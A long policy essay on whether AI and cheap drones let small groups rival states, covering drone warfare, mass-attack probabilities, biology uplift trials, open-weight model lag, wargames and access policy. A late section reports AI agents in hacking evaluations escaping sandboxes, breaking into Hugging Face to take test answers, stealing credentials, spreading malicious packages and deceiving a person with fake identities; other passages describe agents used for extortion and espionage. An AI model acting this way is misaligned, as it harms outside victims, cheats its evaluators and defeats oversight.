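*A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, a spring 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, predicts that AI and drones will divide states into two kinds. Governments used to rely on distance to protect bases, power stations and command centres deep inside their territory. Cheap drones that find their own targets remove this protection, so a small group can attack infrastructure far away. Fragile states can then no longer keep people safe, so they lose their legitimacy. They survive in name while warlords or companies with drones provide what order there is. Strong states respond by watching their citizens with AI, closing their borders and policing dissent before it turns violent. The essay predicts that this will amount to a police state, and suggests that people may have to accept much of it to avoid something worse.

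Its two main examples are from June 2025. On 1 June, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in cargo trucks and attacked bombers as far away as Siberia. The Ukrainians had trained software on photographs of an old bomber in a museum to recognise the aircraft and their weakest points. The drones flew autonomously at first, and human pilots then took over. On 13 June, drones that Israel launched from inside Iran destroyed radars and missile sites just before Israeli aircraft began bombing. Israel had used AI to help select these targets from a mass of intelligence.

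States carried out both operations. The drones were cheap, but Ukraine and Israel also needed intelligence services that could find the targets and smuggle the drones past hostile police. Israel then had an air force ready to exploit the gap in Iran's defences. A guerrilla group that destroyed the same radars would have had no aircraft to send through it. Few armed groups have comparable resources, though the essay treats the operations as proof of what "small, sophisticated actors" can do. Neither attack took territory, and the essay concedes that Ukraine's did not change the front line.

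Colombia provides better evidence for the argument. In September 2026, three drones hit an air-traffic radar near Candelaria, part of a project worth more than 370 billion pesos, or about $100 million. In May, the authorities found an explosive drone guided by fibre-optic cable near Bogotá's main airport. Both incidents suggest that armed groups can threaten expensive infrastructure outside the areas they dominate. But 71% of the attacks since 2023 took place in four of the country's 32 departments, where the groups were already strong.

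Mali fits the essay's description of a fragile state, but its government had lost the north to rebels long before the rebels had drones. The government retook Kidal with the help of more air power than the rebels had, but held it for only two and a half years before losing it again. Drones have made the war more destructive and the government more dependent on Russia, but they have not yet determined who governs.

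There is less evidence that states harden. Colombia has restricted imports of drone parts to two ports, and plans no-fly zones and a law to make components traceable. These are ordinary security measures, far short of the total surveillance the essay predicts. A strong state might go much further after a serious attack at home, but these three regions provide no evidence on that.

### The air above and the ground below

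FIP compares what the groups have gained to what the Colombian state gained 25 years ago, when it acquired aircraft that let it move troops quickly and bomb guerrillas from above. The comparison overstates the groups' power if it means equal strength, because the government still has helicopters, precision bombs and American intelligence, and small drones can't move troops. But the state is no longer almost alone in being able to attack from the air in Colombia, as it was for about two decades. The same has happened in Mali.

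The state's monopoly has therefore eroded most clearly in low-altitude air power. Its ability to win a planned battle has eroded much less. Drones have not given any group a tax system or courts, though many of these groups governed neighbourhoods and villages before they had drones. The loss matters most at the small, permanent posts that a state uses to maintain its claim to a place after the main force has left. The Colombian army can still fight its way into El Tambo, but the police officers who stay behind now need a working jammer, which they will probably have to replace every few months.

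## Why individuals and small groups can do mass harm without rivalling the state

To rival the state, an armed group that bombs a Colombian police base must then control the surrounding area. It needs recruits, money and people to govern it, and it has to survive the army's return. Someone who only wants to kill as many people as possible needs none of that, and may need to succeed only once.

Suppose a group has to survive twenty crises before it is securely in power, with a 90% chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so even a strong group will probably fail at some point. Repetition favours the attackers in mass killing, because each further attempt raises their chance of succeeding at least once.

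### One success among many attempts

If an attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When *n* people try independently, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If 1,000 willing people each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The table shows the result for other values.

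| Chance per person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the true values of *n* or *p* for any kind of mass killing, but the formula shows that even imperfect policing greatly reduces the risk. If the police foil nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the 63% falls to 9.5%.

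Real attempts are not independent. If all 1,000 people get the same plan from the same AI model, it may fail for all of them. Suppose the plan has a 50% chance of being useless and a 50% chance of giving each person a 0.2% chance of success. Each person's average chance of success is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success falls to 43%. A first successful attack, however, would raise the risk of more, because it would show imitators that such attacks are possible.

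### Why a stronger army does not deter them

Threats of punishment deter people who expect to survive and be identified. The strength of a threat is roughly the chance of being caught multiplied by how bad the punishment would be for the attacker. If either is zero, the threat has no effect, however many soldiers the state has.

The nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 expected to die, so the most powerful military in the world could not deter them with threats. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, expected to stay anonymous. He posted or planted bombs for 17 years, and the FBI caught him only after his brother recognised his writing. The FBI took seven years to name the scientist it held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, and by then he had killed himself.

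Deterrence still works on thieves who want to spend what they steal, and on governments that might shelter attackers, because a government can be found and punished. Few people are beyond its reach, but under the formula, their small number doesn't keep the risk low if each person's chance of success rises.

### Motive and ability

The few people who want to kill on a huge scale have mostly lacked the skill to do it. Dario Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people with the skill very rarely have the motive. Someone able to make a biological weapon has probably spent years earning a doctorate and tends to be disciplined, with a good career and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who does want to kill strangers might carry out a school shooting but could not release a plague.

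Amodei fears that AI will break this link. A model could guide an ordinary person through a process that takes weeks or months, much as technical support staff talk a customer through a repair. The loner would then have the expert's ability without the expert's reasons for restraint.

In an invented example, 1,000 unskilled people want to commit mass murder and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, while two hostile experts each have a 5% chance. By the formula, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 10%, nearly all of it from the experts. If AI raises each unskilled person's chance to 0.1% and leaves the experts' chances unchanged, the total rises to about 67%, most of it from people the police had no reason to watch.

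Amodei argues that some key steps and much practical know-how were never on Google. He is replying to sceptics who used to say that everything an attacker could learn from a model was already there. He says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

Amodei takes most seriously the objection that people may not want to attack with a disease. Such an attack would take months of careful work, and most disturbed people lack the patience. A disease can also infect its maker, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Amodei calls this flimsy protection, since motives change and the September 11 hijackers were patient. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible.

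The objection probably deserves more weight than he gives it. Ordinary people already have easy ways to kill dozens of others, and hardly anyone uses them. But if only one person in ten million were willing to start a plague and able to persist, there would still be about 800 such people worldwide.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball through luck rather than wise policy.

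His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before physicists did the research. If bombs had been easy to make, governments could not have kept the secret for long, and somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

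Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world with these features:

- States cannot reliably watch individuals and stop them from acting.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

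He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably not last long, because only one team would have to do it.

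Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and thinks only that nobody should be confident it is false. Its threshold is also very high. Fifteen per cent of today's world population is about 1.2 billion people, so an attack that killed a million would be by far the worst terrorist attack in history and still fall short by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Omniviolence and the survival of states

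The political scientist Daniel Deudney uses the word "omniviolence" for a world where almost anyone can kill on a mass scale. The philosopher Émile Torres popularised the term in a 2019 *Nautilus* essay, *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready*. The essay's main measure is the ratio of killers to killed, which falls as technology lets fewer people kill more. Torres argues that people accept a state's rule in return for security, so states that cannot provide it will become obsolete.

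The number of people needed to do mass harm depends on whom one counts. Twelve men flew the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, but more than 100,000 had worked on making the bomb. Counting only the people who carry out an attack makes an enormous organisation look like a small group. AI could reduce the total number needed if it also replaced the people who make the weapons.

The ratio of attackers to victims has not fallen steadily either. The nineteen hijackers on September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people, or more than 150 per hijacker, and no small group has killed as many in one attack in the 25 years since. Most drone attacks in Colombia have killed nobody, although small drones feature in many predictions of omniviolence.

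Even if the ratio does fall sharply, states would not necessarily become obsolete, because people would need something better to replace them. A militia can guard a street, but it can't detect an epidemic, make a vaccine or trace the person who started the outbreak. After the September 11 attacks, Americans' trust in their federal government rose to its highest level in decades, and Congress gave the government new powers.

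States have also survived disasters far deadlier than any terrorist attack. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of England's people between 1348 and 1350. The crown went on collecting taxes and fighting France, and in 1351 Parliament passed a law to hold down the wages of the surviving labourers. The government had protected almost nobody from the plague, but it kept its monopoly on violence, to the extent that a medieval state had one.

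Bostrom starts from nearly the same premise as Torres but mostly reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that if nuclear bombs were easy to make, the survivors would accept informers, constant surveillance and harsh punishment for owning banned materials, so omniviolence would make the state much stronger. He also describes a darker outcome, in which law and order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. That would end the state, but only after destruction on a scale that few technologies could cause. A lower killer-to-killed ratio is therefore a good reason to fear for people's lives, but it gives little reason to expect the end of government.

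### What a laboratory trial found

The stakes of these arguments are highest in biology, and researchers have now tested part of them. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them no instructions beyond safety training.

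Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had access to the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance. Experts had expected 27%, and experienced forecasters 12%.

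AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most procedures. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes Amodei's "doubling" but not his "tripling", although Anthropic was measuring different things.

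So few participants completed the whole sequence that the trial was a weak test of AI's effect on completion. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The results make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for people with four hours of training in how to use them, but they don't prove that AI is useless to novices. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

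The five people who finished without AI show that a few untrained people can complete these tasks in eight weeks with no teacher. Forecasters had expected even more participants to do so. But the 6.6% completion rate is not a suitable value for *p* in the formula. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps and tested the tasks separately, so nobody carried out a complete project, let alone made a weapon.

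By contrast, AI helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on hard biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

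Together, the two experiments suggest that by mid-2025 AI had largely removed the shortage of knowledge but not the shortage of practical skill. Both used models that are well over a year old. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that newer AI agents can run some specialised design software by themselves, which lets more people use the software and lets experts test far more designs. In a note for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers points out that the trial covered only novices and that studying teams of experts will be much harder.

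It is also unclear how much novices contribute to the total risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double. This could mean that they attribute about a quarter of the risk to people whom AI would help in this way, since multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged would double the total.

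AI developers set their own thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic has one for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that its stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

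Claude Opus 4, one of the models the novices used, was the first model Anthropic released with the extra protection, in May 2025. The company added the protection as a precaution against a danger that did not show up in the later trial. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling, so its result does not justify removing the protection, especially from much better models.

### AI-assisted crime, and a theft by a state

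Hacking needs no laboratory, so criminals can turn a model's help into harm much more directly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. An operation like that would once have needed a team. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

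States use the same tools. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Anthropic's AI agent to try to hack about thirty targets. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work, and the group got into a small number of the targets.

The largest recent theft was also the work of a state, North Korea, according to the FBI (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of Binance's own AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI.

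The Binance theft is poor evidence that AI gives individuals the power of states. The thieves could prepare for months because a government protected them from arrest. A lone hacker with the same AI would have had to find somewhere to hide and a way to launder billions of dollars. The extortion of 17 organisations is better evidence, because one person did the work of several. Neither crime killed people on a large scale. Amodei thinks hacking is much less likely to do that than biological attacks are, and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up with it.

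### How quickly dangerous abilities spread

Anthropic could detect the extortion because the criminal was using a model that ran on Anthropic's own computers. A developer can watch what people do with such a model, block dangerous answers and close accounts. It can't do any of this with private copies of an open-weight model, so these controls can hold back any given ability for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

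*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

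Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. All of these estimates are based on models that the public can use, so the lag behind the companies' unreleased models is greater.

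A lag of three to seven months is a short time for a government to repair software in hospitals and power stations, and a very short time for anyone to build vaccine factories. But a broad index may understate the lag in the abilities that matter most for mass harm.

Moonshot tried to lengthen the lag in hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from the data and exercises it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version trained with that material.

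Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore reduced the gain by about a sixth, or 9.5 points out of 57.5. The released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, probably because finding flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to improve.

Independent testers also found large gains. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the score rose from 58% to 95% on one hacking test and from 41% to 64% on a broader index. Other tests show a clear gap, such as ExploitGym, where Kimi scored 20.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, according to figures in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from the removal.

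Removing material from a model's training data is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the ability, and people with its parameters can usually train the refusal away. To restore missing knowledge, they have to find the material and pay for the training. Kimi K3 had no such protection, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks when British and American government evaluators tested it, The Decoder reports.

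But one developer's restraint only helps if others show it too. On Moonshot's own test, a DeepSeek model scored 85.7%, higher than Moonshot's Kimi. Ding and Anderson report, however, that Tencent also reduced its latest model's hacking abilities and that Alibaba kept its new flagship's parameters private. If most Chinese developers showed similar restraint, their models' lag in hacking could grow even while their lag in general capabilities shrank.

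The size of the best open-weight models also slows their spread. IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1.4 terabytes even after compression, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. A lone attacker would have to rent computers from a company that might notice, or use a smaller and weaker model. This protection will weaken as small models improve.

### What still stops small groups

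An obvious objection is that an attacker needs materials, practical skill, a place to work and a way to avoid discovery, as well as knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, thousands of followers and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack apparently hurt nobody. In 1995 it killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Aum had ministries modelled on the Japanese government's, but police raided its buildings within days of the attack and arrested its leader within two months.

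A series of obstacles protects well because an attacker must overcome all of them, so the chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 25% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all five is about 0.1%, the figure in the opening example. If AI guarantees success at one stage, that chance quadruples to 0.4%, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 attackers succeeds rises from about 62% to 98%.

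A single hard stage can undo that. If one of the stages that AI can't help with has a 1% chance of success instead of 25%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people succeeds falls to about 14%, even if AI makes another stage certain. But if AI made every other stage certain, someone would almost certainly succeed, because ten of the 1,000 would be expected to get past the 1% stage. So the objection is strong while several obstacles remain, but it weakens quickly as AI removes them.

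Some obstacles are lower than they should be. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled a test order containing the sequence of a dangerous virus. No federal law required them to check the order. The need for practical skill has been a stronger obstacle, as the trial with novices showed, but laboratories are automating more of their work, and a person who can rent a machine or hire a contractor needs less skill.

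Plots that need many people are easier to expose, because the police may need only one informer. If each member independently has a 5% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does is 23% in a group of five and 92% in a group of fifty. AI that lets one person do the work of fifty removes 49 possible informers. A company may still notice and report that person if they use a model on its computers, but nobody else need know about the plot if they run a private copy of an open-weight model.

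## What each threat demands of national security planners

Unlike a lone attacker, an AI company that was becoming more powerful than its government would have thousands of employees who might inform on it, but most of them would have nothing illegal to report. Planners therefore need a separate threat model for each actor, stating who might attack, by what means, for what purpose, and what would stop them.

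| Actor | Aim | Ability required | Likely warning | Does deterrence work? | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Refuse the government's orders and survive | AI far ahead of everyone else's, and a way to outlast the loss of power, money or staff | Months, but mostly hidden inside the company | Yes, until the company can outlast the punishment | Outside inspection of unreleased models, and a second supplier |
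| Insiders | Control the state's own forces | Machines or people who will obey an illegal order | Years of small legal changes, then a few hours | Only while the plotters fear that they might fail | Several people who can each refuse or delay |
| Armed group | Hold territory | Fighters, money and cheap drones | Long, because it is usually fighting already | Weakly | Up-to-date jammers and police who stay |
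| Small group or individual | Kill or destroy on a large scale | Knowledge, materials and one success | Often none | Hardly, if the attackers expect to die or stay anonymous | Software repairs, disease surveillance and checks on materials |

Deterrence works best on companies, even though they could become the most powerful of the three actors. A company's executives want to keep their money and their freedom, and they can't hide a data centre. A threat to arrest them or cut off the electricity is credible only until the company's AI can prevent both, so officials have to make the threat early.

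The threat of punishment can backfire with insiders. Yoon's life sentence may deter a future South Korean president who doubts that a coup would work. But it gives a president who has already sent in the troops a strong reason to continue, because he would choose the prosecutors if the coup succeeded.

Armed groups give planners the longest warning, but it helps little without the equipment to act on it. Colombia has faced drone attacks since 2023 and still has far too few jammers. Another threat does little to deter a commander whom the air force is already trying to kill, although he may respond to the offer of a deal.

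The defences against small groups work even if nobody knows who the attacker is, and they will probably matter more as AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease the shortage. That would help lone hackers a lot, since states and companies could already hire experts.

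### RAND's five problems

RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has done much of the public planning work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee what AGI could bring:

1. **Wonder weapons.** One side suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
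2. **Systemic shifts in power.** Armed forces adopt AI on a large scale, and the balance between countries changes.
3. **Nonexperts empowered to develop weapons of mass destruction.** AI acts as a "malicious mentor" to people who lack the skill.
4. **Artificial entities with agency.** An AI system acts independently, against the wishes of the people who built or ran it.
5. **Instability.** The race to build AGI, or fear of losing it, starts a conflict.

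Mitre is right to list systemic shifts and empowered nonexperts separately. He argues from military history that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. An army has to retrain its units and rebuild its supply lines before a new weapon changes the balance of power, whereas a nonexpert may need only one success. A country could gain power from such a shift and still lose a city to a nonexpert, and buying AI for its army faster would not have prevented that loss.

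The four actors in the table fit this list unevenly. Small groups belong under the third problem. Armed groups partly belong under the second, because cheap drones change the contest Mitre calls "hiders versus finders", though he is writing about national armies. An AI company could hold a wonder weapon, but his example is a strike on a foreign enemy, and he mentions corporations only as competitors in the race. Insiders who turn the state's own AI against its laws do not appear.

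*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) leaves a similar gap. The three threats it covers are rival states, uncontrolled AI and "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

This probably has more to do with the job of a defence planner than with ignorance. Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the government would do if a leading company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. In an accompanying video, he adds that one difficulty is that the government isn't developing the technology itself. But defence ministries exist to plan against foreign enemies and terrorists. Few officials are assigned to plan against their own suppliers, and fewer still could safely plan against their own president.

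In a June talk, Mitre warned that fixing one problem can make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a government that gives its best AI company more money and data to win the race against China makes that company harder to control.

### What officials did in RAND's exercises

RAND has run hundreds of simulated AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In a typical session, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers. They hear about a crisis and recommend a response, and then the crisis changes.

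Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of a game that begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected:

- If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt a Chinese move against Taiwan.
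- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks.

A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. By then, a government that had guessed on the first day that China was responsible might have been moving warships towards China, the country whose help it most needed.

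The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots. They noticed that most people who could analyse a hostile AI work for AI companies, so the government would need those companies' help in the crisis.

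Another game tested how officials would treat a company with extraordinary AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says it has crossed the AGI threshold and asks for government support. The players wanted a way to judge whether such claims were true. Many also favoured more investment, looser energy rules, and access to sensitive or classified data for AI companies. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. These measures may help the United States beat China, but they would also help a company advance faster while leaving out some of the officials who might have noticed that it was becoming too strong.

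Senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a different difficulty in exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran for *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded and promoted the company that made it. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The players also had to rely on the company's own account of how dangerous its model was. Then an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, so influence over the first company could no longer solve the problem.

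These games are evidence of what informed people think of in two hours, which may differ from what a government would do over weeks. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. No player in these scenarios had to respond to a chief executive or a president trying to seize power, so the results are of little use for the first two rows of the table.

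### Attacks that nobody ordered

A milder version of the Robot Insurgency problem occurred in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Investigators could reconstruct what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, but they did not know which model powered the agent or who was running it.

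Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the breach during a test of their hacking ability. The models had no direct internet access, so they found a previously unknown flaw in a piece of software and used it to reach the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure what they could do. The company later acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

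The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The models were told to find hidden data in a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a password or key it had stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

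Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran one exercise 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions, spread over ten runs. The institute had deliberately given its test agents internet access. In the worst of them, Anthropic's agent invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve malicious code. The institute said none of the actions caused real-world harm.

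When investigators trace an ordinary cyberattack, they hope the computers, tools and motive will all point to the same culprit. In the British case, a government body ran the test, an American company had built the model, and nobody wanted the result. A foreign investigator who traced the agent to the institute could reasonably have concluded that the British government was attacking people. If the target had been another country's power grid, its officials might have had to decide on retaliation before anyone in London knew what had happened.

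Threatening retaliation would not help here, because it can't deter an AI system, and the people running the test never planned the attack. But developers can be deterred from carelessness because they have money to lose. Fines or lawsuits over badly isolated tests could deter them as threats of retaliation deter hostile states.

Because of the break-ins, a company or government that deliberately broke into a rival's systems could now claim that a test had gone wrong, and the best evidence against that claim would be in its own files. Even an honest company can misjudge that evidence at first. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real.

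Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. OpenAI likewise thinks its models were fixated on passing the test. So these agents only partly match Mitre's "artificial entities", because they went beyond what anyone intended but were pursuing goals that people had given them.

### Who should have the most powerful AI?

The threats from small groups and from AI companies call for opposite policies on access to dangerous models. Restricting a model to a few trusted organisations keeps it from a hostile loner but makes each of those organisations more powerful. No organisation has a special advantage if everyone can use the model, but then the loner can use it too.

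To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each holder of a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. Suppose also that a single holder has a 10% chance of seizing power, and that this chance is inversely proportional to the number of organisations that hold the model.

| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance that someone seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
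| 10 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100, after vetting that makes each holder ten times safer | 1.0% | 0.1% |

With these numbers, a hundred vetted holders are safer than one holder or ten unvetted ones. The real numbers could be very different, and power may not spread evenly, since a company with far more chips can run far more copies of the same model. But the example suggests that who gets access can matter as much as how many do.

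Hendrycks and his co-authors concentrate on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. They propose three sets of measures, modelled on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips and stop them from being smuggled. Developers would protect their models' parameters from theft. They would also build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as DNA manufacturers can refuse an order for a known pathogen.

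Better protection of model parameters is overdue. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised discussions in which experts worried that many AI companies have security more like that of a university or a start-up. But better security also makes a company's own access to its model more exclusive. Chip tracking doesn't have this drawback, because officials who know where the chips are can also see how much computing power a company is gathering.

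The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for biology, because a few factories make the most advanced chips, much as a few plants enrich uranium. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that "diffusion" describes modern biology better than "proliferation", because companies, universities and even hobbyists can now alter organisms, and officials may not know which new ones to look for. Controls on AI models may slow the spread of biological knowledge, but they can't take back equipment people already have.

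Cotra addresses the opposite danger, that one company could become too powerful. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. She would also require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to train a model to be secretly loyal to them. An outside body would need to check compliance with both rules. Cotra also considered keeping several companies level with one another, but she thinks this would be hard to arrange and that a closer race would leave less time for safety work.

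The two plans conflict less than they seem to. A company can sell the use of a model while keeping its parameters secure, so Cotra's first rule is compatible with good security. Her second rule helps against both dangers, since a model that obeys the law should refuse to help a terrorist make a plague or an executive overthrow the government. It would do less against a president who could change the law or present an illegal order as a legal one. It also fails if someone steals the parameters and retrains the model to disregard the law, which is a good reason to combine it with the security that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

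### Deciding whether to release a dangerous model

The conflict returns when a company has to decide whether to release a model that is excellent at finding software flaws and designing viruses. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' approach, the company would keep the model's parameters secret and block dangerous requests. Cotra's first rule would require it to sell the model to everyone or stop using it.

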